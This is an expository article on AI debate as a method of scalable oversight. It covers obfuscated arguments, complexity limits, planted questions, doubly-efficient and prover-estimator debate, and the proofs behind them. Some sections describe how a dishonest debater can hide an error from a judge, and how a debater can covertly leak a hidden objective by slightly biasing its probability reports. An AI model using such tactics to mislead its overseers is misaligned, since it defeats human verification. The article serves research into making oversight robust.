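Outside cryptography, the evidence that both debaters can fail to find the error in a false argument comes from OpenAI's physics debates of 2019 and 2020. The first judges the team recruited online were often inattentive. After that, the team accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. Another participant, who did not see the debate, ruled on what a puzzle's wording meant so that the debaters would not spend time on definitions.

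Barnes and Christiano wrote obfuscated arguments for three of the puzzles, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They found no easy way to locate the error without looking at every claim, and at the early splits it was unclear which half of the tree contained the flaw. As far as they could tell, someone could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied. Similar arguments worked in free-form debates, though a dishonest debater there has simpler tactics, such as changing the subject.

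Barnes and Christiano also drew two honest argument trees for comparison. Each already had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. At the leaf where the debaters disagreed most, one gave the claim a probability of about 100% and the other gave it 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

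The bar is so high because of the debaters' scoring rule. If "about 100%" means 99.9%, honest Alice's 99.9% beats Bob's 96% under the logarithmic score only if the judge thinks the claim is more than 98.9% likely to be true. A layperson who has just read a short claim about buoyancy will rarely be that sure of it.

Yet a dishonest Bob needs only a small disagreement at each leaf. If he gives 30 independent claims a probability of 96% each, he implies only a 29% chance that all of them are true. He can therefore reject a correct argument without differing from Alice by more than four percentage points on any of them.

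An honest debater's tree of claims for a puzzle about three icebergs shows how hard it can be to argue for a right answer. The tree had more than 20 claims, although only one branch had reached a leaf. Barnes and Christiano thought the debater would probably lose if the judge examined one of the claims, because the debater hadn't thought enough about which sources could support it. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

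This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how often such arguments win. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. They had come up with a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that someone could become good at making them with practice. They had not systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws. A reader of their post noticed that in the ball-on-a-string debate, the honest side gave the probabilities one would expect from someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

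The same reader suggested that Bob should start a debate about whether Alice's argument is of this suspicious kind. A reply under the post called this the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough. A physicist may correctly sense that an argument is needlessly messy, but that sense comes from having solved many problems and is hard to defend to someone who hasn't. Barnes told Filan that she might find an argument about mechanics fishy if it avoided energy, because energy arguments are usually simpler. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and a judge is often in that position.

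### Amplification has the same problem

Barnes and Christiano believe that the problem of obfuscated arguments limits amplification as well as debate, even though nobody in amplification has a side to defend. The counterpart of an obfuscated argument in amplification is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer.

Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and asks each of 1,000 copies of the model whether a different interval contains a factor. No copy can search its interval, so each gives the most likely answer, which is no. At least 998 of them are right. The person combines the answers with AND and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. Each copy did about as well as it could, and a spot check of a few intervals would almost certainly find no error.

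A good decomposition that leads to a right answer can look just like this one, and telling them apart may require unpacking the whole tree. The problem therefore comes from how the question is split, and removing the opponent does not solve it. Debate gives Alice a motive to find splits that hide an error, whereas in amplification someone would have to choose one by accident, or a model that helps choose the subquestions would have to learn to prefer them.

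### Why bounded debaters reach only MA

Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power. They had hoped that a model could use its own compact concepts to handle arguments far too large to write out in human terms, and unpack only the disputed part for the judge. After the physics debates, they considered this hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, people can trust a debate only on questions in the class MA.

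MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and gives Arthur a proof. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and may toss coins. A problem is in MA if, whenever the answer is yes, Arthur accepts some proof with probability at least two thirds, and whenever the answer is no, he rejects every proof with probability at least two thirds. MA is NP with a checker who can use randomness and is allowed a small risk of error. It lies inside PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is much smaller.

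We can see the limit by treating honest Alice as the proof. If she is a polynomial-time program, Merlin can send her code to Arthur. Bob is also a polynomial-time program, so Arthur can simulate a debate between them, act as the judge, toss coins for any random choices and accept if Alice wins. If the debate is complete and sound, Arthur will usually get the right answer, so the question was already in MA. Debate may save the judge a lot of time, but it does not extend the range of questions that people can settle.

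In this picture, Merlin has to find a good Alice, and in practice training does this. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought that debate might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person to understand, as long as those arguments were small compared with the computation used in training.

Knowing something is often easier than proving it to a layperson. An expert can be justified in having 90% confidence in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that supports that confidence and that a layperson can check at every step. The expert's concepts make the reasoning short, and the expert may trust those concepts because of years of experience. A model that has learned useful shortcuts from its training data is in the same position. If it has to argue without them, the argument may become so long and unfamiliar that the model can no longer find errors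 in it. Even if the model can still find errors, the judge may not believe that it can.

Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough. They concluded that researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or find a way to trust what models learn from data without debating each case.

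### Planted questions

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores the first option. In the factoring debate, Alice makes claims about whether intervals contain a factor, even though she can't tell. Bob can't show that any particular claim is false, so the paper proposes letting him show that she can't answer questions of this kind.

Bob picks two large primes, keeps them secret and multiplies them. He then gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice, as in cross-examination, and asks whether various intervals contain a factor. These questions are as hard for her as the original one, but Bob knows the answers because he chose the factors. The post calls this a trapdoor.

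If the copy answers wrongly, Bob can move the debate to his planted question and show the judge the factor that Alice denied. If the copy answers correctly, he has to return to the original argument and dispute one of its steps. An Alice who could answer such questions would pass the test without penalty.

The repair works only if Bob can produce hard questions together with their answers and Alice can't tell his questions from the ones that arise in real debates. In the factoring example, he must choose his primes the same way as whoever made the original number. If his numbers look different, Alice can bluff on the original and admit she doesn't know the answer for his.

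Bob would struggle to plant a question based on a cryptographic hash function. Such a function scrambles its input into a short output, and no one knows an efficient way to work backwards. The question gives part of the input and asks for a remainder that makes the output equal a fixed target. Anyone can check a solution quickly by running the function. But to plant the question, Bob would need an input that produces the target, and finding even one is as hard as the puzzle he wants to test Alice on.

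Planting becomes easy if the target can differ from one question to the next. Bob can then choose the whole input at random, run the function, and use the output as the target. He knows a solution, and Alice can't tell his target from a random one. The post suggests that freedom to choose the output may be what matters, since it also allows planting in several other well-known hard problems.

The post describes an attempt to turn this into a general rule, which turned out to demand too much. The rule would be that whenever debaters might have to find something that passes a certain check, they are about as likely to have to find something that fails it. Bob could then pick a candidate at random, run the check and ask whichever question his candidate answers. In a road network, for example, a computer can quickly decide whether two towns are connected by a route no longer than a given length.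 The reversed question asks whether they are connected by a longer route that never visits the same place twice. This is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Under the rule, debaters who could answer the easy question would also have to face the hard one.

In the discussion under the post, a reader asked why Alice's copy couldn't answer "I don't know" to every planted question. According to the reply, it could. Not knowing would count against Alice only if the judge had reason to believe that the planted questions were about as hard as the original. The researchers did not know how to state that assumption in a useful form, and they could not make the protocol work.

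Another reader thought that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in special circumstances that one could learn to recognise, because the doubt has to spread over so many leaves. The reply was that weaker versions are probably common. For example, if someone asks for the best design of something, Alice can offer the best she has found while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. In most such cases, Bob can win if he gets more computing time than Alice had, so one could test her answer by giving him that time and seeing whether the answer changes. This test works poorly for factoring, because extra time brings Bob no closer to an answer he can show the judge until he finds a factor.

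## What does it cost to write the whole argument out?

An obfuscated argument works because Alice can assert things that neither debater can check. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, prevents this by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can then check every step himself and needs the judge for only one of them. The judge's work stays small however long the argument is, but the debaters have to produce and check all of it.

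### Three costs

The 2018 PSPACE theorem put no limit on how long an honest debater could compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead describe a protocol by three quantities: the honest debater's computing time, the judge's computing time, and the number of questions the judge asks people. A protocol is doubly efficient if an honest debater runs in polynomial time and the judge needs far less time, ideally asking people a number of questions that does not grow with the size of the problem.

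These limits apply only to the honest debater, who must win even if the debater defending the wrong answer has unlimited computing power. The 2023 paper uses this requirement to formalize the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. The objection about ability does not apply to these theorems, since a liar gains nothing from being more powerful than the honest debater. But the theorems do need an honest debater who can carry out the entire computation, and they prove only that honesty wins, not that training will produce an honest debater.

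The name comes from research on delegated computation, in which someone with a slow computer pays the owner of a fast one to run a program and wants to check the result without rerunning it. The standard methods need the program's exact definition, which nobody can supply for human judgement, and the main theorems about checking a single untrusted machine fail once a computation includes calls to a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this by having two machines compete.

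### Naming one bad step

Suppose that answering a question takes T steps, each of which is either a mechanical operation or a question of human judgement. If everyone would judge each question the same way, the protocol is short:

1. Alice writes the full transcript, which ends in her answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

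*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of an AI that drafts laws. Robert Moses, who held no elected office, wrote New York State laws in which a few phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who sponsored them did not notice. In a debate, Alice might go through a draft clause by clause and record what each one allows. Bob, an equally skilled lawyer, would look for the phrase that matters, and a person would read only the clause he picked and the definitions it relies on.

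If Alice's transcript contains an error, as it must when her answer is wrong, Bob can always find it by running the computation himself and looking for the first entry where hers differs from his. That entry must be wrong because everything before it matches. If Alice is honest, any step he names will pass the check. The bluff about RSA-2048 fails under these rules because "this interval contains no prime factor" is not a single step. Alice would have to write out the divisions that support it, and there are far too many for any computer to finish.

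Each debater does about T log T work, where the log T factor comes from keeping track of positions in the transcript. The table compares this protocol with two others from the same paper, leaving out constant factors. S is the memory the computation uses, l is the length of a question to a person, and K is how sensitive the result is to small errors in the judgements.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human queries |
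|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Full transcript | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Full transcript, uncertain judgement | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

Halving also works here, because Bob can now run the disputed stretch. But the judge has to read a complete state of the computation in every round, which is slow if the states are large.

The debaters predict human judgements, and during training a real person answers only the disputed question. Once the system is in use, people answer no questions and rely on Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

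This leaves a gap where people are reliably wrong. If most reviewers would miss a certain statistical mistake, a transcript that contains it counts as correct, and Bob gains nothing by pointing it out. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work with a judge who errs on some questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list bias in human judgement as future work in their conference slides.

### When people disagree

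Often there is no single human answer to predict, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat a judgement as random, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen person. Alice then has to state how likely a person is to say yes.

Their example is a meta-analysis of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. A researcher gives Alice a plan. She must search for studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. She then combines the results statistically and looks for reasons why the studies differ. As she works, she records everything relevant, such as the passages that led her to exclude a study. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement, and Alice and Bob settle each such question as follows:

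1. Alice states a probability, for example a 75% chance that a person would say the study has a clear flaw.
2. The debaters flip a coin together. Fresh copies of Alice and Bob each name a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The debaters add the numbers and drop any whole part. If the copies say 0.62 and 0.71, the total is 1.33, which leaves 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the answer is yes and Alice excludes the study.
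3. Bob either lets this stand or stops the debate. If he stops it, the judge puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the final entry in the transcript decides it.

The joint coin flip stops Alice from claiming that 1,024 coin tosses would all come up heads, which halving could not do. She no longer chooses the outcomes, because the result is random if either of the two numbers is random. To get the outcomes she wants, she has to misstate a probability, which Bob can challenge.

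Honest Alice wins at least three fifths of these debates, and dishonest Alice wins at most two fifths. Taking the majority result of about 130 debates would reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to about 1%.

### Small errors that add up

Alice can still misstate each probability by slightly less than the judge can detect. Whether this matters depends on how the computation uses the answers.

Suppose it asks 1,000 questions to which everyone would say no, and Alice gives each a 0.1% chance of a yes. If the result is the share of people who say yes, her errors change it by only about 0.1 percentage points. They have a much larger effect if the result is whether the number of yeses is odd. The true number is zero, which is even, but with her probabilities it comes out odd about 43% of the time.

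Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. Let M be the computation, O the true human judgements and O′ a slightly different set of judgements. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input and every O′,

|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

K is about 1 for the share of yeses and more than 400 for the odd-or-even count. For a computation with T steps, K is at most roughly T.

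The larger K is, the more precisely the judge has to measure a disputed probability. The number of human queries grows with K², for the same reason that halving a poll's margin of error takes four times as many people. The protocol saves human effort only when K is well below √T, which is 1,000 for a computation with a million steps.

The 2023 paper defends this condition by arguing that a computation is hardly worth running if tiny errors can overturn it, since even a survey of real people would contain such errors. That is reasonable for a meta-analysis, whose conclusion should not depend on one borderline study, but less so for a claim whose aggregator is AND. If a contract is safe only when 1,000 clauses are all acceptable, lowering each clause's probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the contract's from 100% to 37%. The simple protocol handles such a claim efficiently when everyone agrees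 about every clause, but the version for uncertain judgement does not.

Even when K is 1, the "constant" number of queries needed to settle one disputed study is nearly 20 million human answers under the published rules. The proof leaves wide margins, so a more carefully tuned protocol would need fewer. But the rules require the judge to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point, and an ordinary opinion poll would need about 350,000 respondents for a margin of error that small. Anyone using the protocol in practice would have to accept a much cruder check.

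*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a computer-checked version of the theorem's proof, written in the proof assistant Lean. It proves that the protocol gives the right verdicts, and the only resource it counts is the number of judgements requested. Its constants differ from the published ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the computer-checked constants.

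### When Alice also supplies the solution

In the caffeine example, the researcher wrote the plan. Suppose instead that the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and leaves Alice to devise, justify and carry out a plan. The plan and its justification are then a witness, the kind of evidence that lets someone check a "yes" answer to a problem in NP. Alice states the witness first. Her transcript then records how she checks every part of the justification and carries out the plan. The debate continues as before and takes about the same amount of work.

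If no valid plan supports Alice's answer, the one she offers must fail somewhere, and Bob can find the failure by running the check. He does not need a better plan of his own. Alice has the harder job because she must first find a witness, which may take far longer than checking one. The theorem does not count that time, and she has to learn to do the search through training.

Debaters who run in polynomial time can settle only questions in MA. This version of the protocol already covers all of them, but it saves human effort only when K is small. Li and colleagues call MA a "more limited class of problems" than the 2018 protocol can handle when debaters have unlimited computing power. Later protocols for debaters with limited computing power can therefore only shorten the argument or reduce the judge's work.

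### How many bits must the judge read?

A judge who checks only one step still has to be told where that step is. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript combined, that is always enough for the judge to read. Their model has no human-judgement oracle, and its debaters have unlimited computing power.

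They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. In a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate he means, then three more for its output and two inputs. The total is

log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit with a billion gates, the judge reads 33 bits, 30 of which only specify where to look. If the circuit has few layers, the debaters can instead trace a path from the output down to a single bit of the question, and the judge reads one more bit than there are layers.

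No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads b bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can look at fewer than 2ᵇ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must therefore read at least about log₂ n bits. Letting the judge toss coins saves at most about three bits.

The minimum is about 20 bits for a question a million bits long. Under the paper's own formula, the number of bits the judge needs rises with the size of the circuit, though very slowly, so the paper is too generous in saying that roughly 20 bits are enough however complex the problem is.

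The same method works for any problem that a debate can settle before a polynomial-time judge. After such a debate, the judge would normally calculate who won. Instead, Alice writes out that calculation too, and Bob names a faulty gate in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that is the same for all questions of a given length.

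The formula also connects debate to an old problem about circuits. Suppose someone proved that a particular problem in NP requires the judge to read at least log₂ n + 6 bits. Since log₂ s + 3 bits are always enough, log₂ s would have to be at least log₂ n + 3, so any circuit for the problem would need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound the paper cites for an explicit problem is about 5n, so proving that the judge must read even slightly more than the minimum would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

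However, the time a person needs does not depend much on the number of bits. Reading a step number takes a moment, whereas deciding whether a study has a clear flaw could take an afternoon. The result shows that pointing the judge to the right place takes few bits, but it does not bound the time needed to judge what is there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the number of bits changes when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge has to consult people.

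### What a correct verdict leaves out

Completeness and soundness concern only who wins. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines what else Alice can do with the transcript while still winning. In its model, she has a task objective, which is to win, and a hidden objective that the rules do not mention. For example, in a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, Alice may also want to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can prove that the bridge is unsafe with evidence chosen to point to neglected maintenance as well.

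The paper's main result concerns the protocol for uncertain judgement. Alice wants to reveal one hidden bit, such as whether maintenance was to blame. She estimates every probability honestly, then raises them all by a small amount Δ if the bit is yes, or lowers them by Δ if it is no. The judge has to tolerate small errors because honest estimates contain them. If Δ is small enough, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the true probability that the computation outputs yes.

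Over T steps, the shift adds about ΔT extra yeses, while chance moves the total by about √T. A reader who knows roughly what to expect can therefore begin to work out the bit when Δ²T reaches about 1. The proof shows that the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the whole bit is revealed. It assumes that every probability lies between 1% and 99%, because Alice can't shift the probability of a nearly certain step by much.

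With the published constants and K equal to 1, the guarantee about winning covers shifts of up to 1/2,400, so revealing the bit would take around six million steps. A short debate would reveal very little this way, and the danger is greatest for the very long transcripts that doubly-efficient debate requires.

Despite the paper's title, Alice is not quite honest in this strategy, because she misreports every probability, though by too little for the rules to penalize. An example in the appendix needs no misreporting. The task is to find any marked entry in a list where one half contains three quarters of the marked entries. A random search always returns a correct entry, but that entry also gives some evidence of which half has more marked entries.

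As a partial remedy, the paper lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps as well as her error on one step. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, but a consistent shift does not, so the judge can detect a shift about √W times smaller. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts her probabilities by a detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time. But the judge has to examine W steps instead of one. Catching a shift of 1/2,400 would take 256 steps, and Alice could then use a smaller shift. The check also covers only this way of leaking information, and she could still choose which true evidence to present.

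### A million steps

The biggest drawback of doubly-efficient debate is the length of the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could have checked from beginning to end with enough care.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* addresses doubts about whether an AI's reasoning can always be put in such a form by using the extended Church–Turing thesis, according to which a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, the human version of an argument is at most polynomially longer than the AI's. This limit is little help in practice, because even squaring an argument's length counts as a polynomial increase.

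The table compares the full transcript with a two-level debate, in which Alice expands only the step that Bob disputes. As before, the AI reasons in 1,000 steps, and each one expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check.

| | Full transcript | Two-level recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Steps Alice writes | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Steps a person checks | 1 | 1 |
| What Bob must be able to judge | Steps that a person could check | The AI's own steps as well |
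| Can Alice hide an error from Bob? | No | Yes, if neither debater can judge some of the AI's steps |

With the full transcript, Alice writes 500 times as much and Bob has to check all of it, but he is certain to find an error if there is one.

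## How can the second debater win without finding the error?

Prover-estimator debate keeps recursion, so Alice still expands only one branch of the claim tree, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw in her argument. Alice must then pick a subclaim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater knows where the flaw is, Alice can't do this reliably, so she no longer benefits from hiding a flaw that she can't find either.

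Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob's job to reviewing code. Finding a bug by reading a program is hard, but a reviewer can often tell which parts are likely to contain one and ask for tests of those parts. The team published the protocol in June 2025 and a version with corrected rules and proofs in July 2026.

### The rules of a round

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice first answers a yes-or-no question, x, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw then produces a yes with that probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives 1/ρ^(d+1). The rules set both d, the depth of the claim tree, and ρ, the stability, which limits how far small errors in the subclaims can change the parent claim.

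The debate then goes through rounds k = d, d − 1, …, 1. Each round starts from a current claim and the probability p̂ₖ that Bob has already given it.

1. Alice says whether p̂ₖ is too high, about right or too low. Her answer, Aₖ, is −1, 0 or +1.
2. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the answers to the subclaims, which means a probability for every combination of true and false. Four subclaims have 16 combinations.
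4. A random draw picks one combination, z, using Bob's probabilities. The aggregator, M_D, turns it into an answer to the current claim, 1 for true or 0 for false, and Alice receives her reward for the round.
5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and the probability Bob gave it becomes p̂ₖ₋₁.

The reward in step 4 is

rₖ = (1/ρᵏ) × Aₖ × (M_D(z) − p̂ₖ).

Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 60%, but his distribution over its subclaims implies 90%. These figures are inconsistent, so at least one is wrong. Alice gains an average of 0.3 times the round's weight if she said 60% was too low, and loses the same amount if she said it was too high. Calculating this doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true.

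At the leaf, where k = 0, Alice again says which way Bob is wrong, and a person's judgement replaces M_D(z). When the leaf concerns a detail that Alice has not yet written down, such as the value of a variable at one step of a program, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies it. As in cross-examination, this prevents her from adjusting the detail to suit the debate so far.

The game is zero-sum between Alice and Bob, and the weights grow by a factor of ρ each round, from 1/ρ^(d+1) for the opening to 1 for the human judgement.

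In earlier recursive debates, Bob chose the branch, so he had to know where the flaw was. Here Alice chooses the branch and has to find a mistake in Bob's estimates, and she earns nothing if neither debater can find one.

### Four parts, one of them broken

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a software change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even whoever wrote it may not know where they are.

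Suppose a change has four parts, and the claim that it is safe to release depends on all four working. A test of the whole change has failed, and both debaters know that exactly one part is broken, but neither knows which. A person can check any single part. The aggregator is AND, the depth is 1, and ρ is 4, so the weights are 1/16 for the opening, 1/4 for the split and 1 for the human judgement.

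Alice says the change is safe. Bob gives this a probability of 0%, so the opening draw goes against her and she receives nothing. She says 0% is too low and splits her claim into four, one for each part. Bob assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of the four combinations in which exactly one part is broken. The main claim is false in all four, so his distribution implies the same 0%, and Alice again receives nothing.

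Bob now estimates that each part has a 75% chance of working. Alice picks one. If she says that 75% is too low, she earns 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, so her average reward is zero. It is also zero if she says that 75% is too high or about right. If she had admitted at the start that the change was not safe, she would have agreed with Bob and received 1/16.

Bob has beaten a false argument without knowing where its error is. The same would happen if Alice claimed that RSA-2048 was prime and divided the possible factors into four ranges. She could gain from Bob's estimates only if she knew something about which range contained a factor.

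The example also shows why Bob gives a joint distribution. If he gave each part a separate 75% chance of working, the chance that all four worked would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. This contradicts his opening estimate of 0%, so Alice would earn about 0.08 from the split, more than the 0.0625 she would get for honesty. Bob can avoid this by conditioning each probability on the earlier subclaims, as in Barnes and Christiano's rules. He gives the first part a 3/4 chance of working, the second 2/3 if the first works, the third 1/2 if the first two work, and the fourth 0 if the first three work.

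Bob's estimates protect him only if Alice knows no more than he does. If she secretly knew which part was broken, she could pick that part, say that 75% was too high, and earn 0.75. She would get twelve times the reward for honesty by exposing the flaw in her own argument. When a reader of the post asked about this case, Irving replied that the protocol needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". He thought Alice should not be able to hide things from Bob if the two are similar models and Bob can see her reasoning or her context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails.

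### When Bob is the one who lies

Bob can also be dishonest. Suppose Alice's claim is true, and she splits it into four true subclaims and each subclaim into four true leaves. The aggregator is still AND and ρ is still 4, but the depth is now 2. Bob says at the opening that her claim has a 0% chance of being true.

In every round, Alice says that Bob's probability is too low and picks the subclaim where his estimate is furthest from the truth. Bob has to decide when to stop lying. The table shows Alice's average reward at each stage, and the first column of rewards is for the case where Bob never lies.

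| Stage | Weight | Bob never lies | Honest from the first split | Honest from the second split | Lies throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1/64 | 1/64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First split | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Second split | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Human judgement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Alice's total | | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

If Bob becomes honest at the first split, his distribution implies that the main claim is certainly true. He has just said it is certainly false, so Alice collects the full weight of the round. He can avoid this by claiming that exactly one of the four subclaims is false, which fits his opening estimate. But he then gives each subclaim a 25% chance of being false, when the real chance is zero. If he keeps lying at the second split, he has to give each leaf a 1/16 chance of being false. The person then finds that Alice's leaf is true, and she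 earns 1/16.

Bob can shrink his error from 100% to 25% to 6.25% by spreading it over more subclaims, but the weight grows fourfold each time, so delaying his return to honesty doesn't help him. The rewards grow by a factor of exactly ρ to prevent any gain from delay. If a split has stability ρ, at least one subclaim must have an error at least 1/ρ times as large as the parent claim's.

In general, if Bob's opening estimate is off by e, Alice's expected payoff is at least

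1/ρ^(d+1) + e × (1/ρ^d − 1/ρ^(d+1)).

The second term is never negative, so Bob can't reduce Alice's payoff by lying. In the table, e is 1, and his lie lowers his own payoff by 3/64.

### The two halves of the theorem

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions where the right answer, whether yes or no, has evidence that people could check step by step given enough time. Problems in NP need such evidence only when the answer is yes.

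For completeness, honest Alice must know the correct answer to every subclaim in her tree, and every split must have stability ρ or better. Suppose that each of these conditions fails for at most a fraction γ of the questions. Then, for at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions, honest Alice satisfies

average payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1).

This holds against every Bob, however much computing power he has.

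Soundness needs neither condition. Alice may split a claim as deviously as she likes, into subclaims that neither debater can answer. For every such Alice, there is a Bob, not too much larger than she is, who keeps her to

average payoff < (fraction of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an allowance that can be made smaller by using a larger Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is needed for the protocol to be useful but not for it to be safe.

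With ρ = 4 and d = 2, honest Alice has an expected reward of about 0.0156 per debate. An Alice who answers 80% of the questions correctly has an expected reward of at most 0.0125 plus η. Honesty is therefore certain to earn Alice more only if η is less than about 0.003.

The payoff gap between an Alice who is always right and one who is always wrong is about 1/ρ^(d+1). A large gap matters because training has to detect the difference from debate results. In ordinary recursive debate, the gap can be as small as 1/q^d if Bob guesses at random.

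The advantage of prover-estimator debate depends on how robust the honest argument is. Suppose each claim rests on nine subclaims, all true, and needs a majority of them to be true. To claim that the parent is certainly false, Bob has to say that at least five of the nine are false, so his average error per subclaim is at least 5/9. The stability is therefore 9/5, or 1.8. In a tree five levels deep, the payoff gap is 1/1.8⁶, about 1 in 34, although the tree has 59,049 leaves. With four subclaims joined by AND, the stability is 4 and the gap over five levels is 1 in 4,096. That is smaller than the 1 in 1,024 that random guessing would give, so the protocol does not improve the signal from an argument in which every step is essential.

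### Estimates that Alice cannot beat

To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to show that Bob can find good enough estimates even when he can't answer the subclaims. They use an idea from forecasting theory. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked what it means for a forecast, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years, to be right when the event happens only once.

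Dwork and colleagues call a forecast outcome indistinguishable if a given set of tests can't distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random from the forecast. In one of their examples, an outcome is certain for half of a population and impossible for the other half, but no efficient method can tell the two groups apart. People with limited computing power can then do no better than forecast 1/2 for everyone, and they couldn't show from the data that this forecast was wrong.

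They also proved that such forecasts can be fairly simple. If each test is a circuit of size s and may distinguish the two kinds of outcome with an advantage of at most ε, a forecasting circuit of size proportional to s/ε² is enough, even when the tests can see the forecasts. This size does not depend on how complicated the truth is.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the answers to the subclaims and Alice tests his estimates. After seeing them, she picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and her reward is the result of the test. Bob's estimates are good enough if replacing the true answers with answers drawn from his distribution changes the average result of every such test by less than some small δ.

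Alice's average reward in a round is therefore less than 2δ. Her reward depends on answers drawn from Bob's distribution. Replacing them with the true answers changes her average by less than δ. The aggregator then gives the true answer to the parent claim, so Alice is betting on whether Bob's earlier estimate for the parent was above or below the truth. That estimate was also indistinguishable from the truth, so this bet earns her less than δ.

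The opening reward works similarly. Bob's opening estimate is indistinguishable from the truth, so Alice matches his draw about as often as she gives the right answer. Her total is therefore at most the reward for her right answers plus (2d + 1)δ, which the proof sets equal to η.

The proof constructs Bob's estimates by online gradient descent, a method that corrects a guess a little at a time. It starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability, then repeats two steps:

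1. Look for a test, built from Alice, that can still tell Bob's estimates from the truth with an advantage of at least δ.
2. If there is one, shift Bob's probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces its advantage.

In the software example, Bob would start by giving each part a 50% chance of working. Alice could say "too low" every time and earn 0.25 on average, so the first corrections would raise his estimates. With another test, Alice might find that he still gives some probability to two parts being broken at once. The corrections stop when Alice knows nothing that would let her improve on his estimates.

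A standard theorem about gradient descent limits the number of corrections to 9 × 2^q/δ². With four subclaims and a δ of 0.1, the limit is 14,400. Hard subclaims do not need more corrections than easy ones, so Bob can have suitable estimates about the factors of RSA-2048 without being able to factor it.

### A Bob that nobody knows how to build

Step 1 compares Bob's estimates with the true answers to the subclaims. If anyone had those answers, there would be no need for a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the algorithm "cannot be run", because finding the truth could take exponential computing time.

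The finished Bob is a circuit that contains a fixed list of corrections and applies them using Alice's abilities, so he does not need the true answers. The proof shows that a short enough list exists but gives no practical way to find one. Training would have to find one, or something as good, from the rewards in actual debates, where the only outside information is a person's judgement of one leaf.

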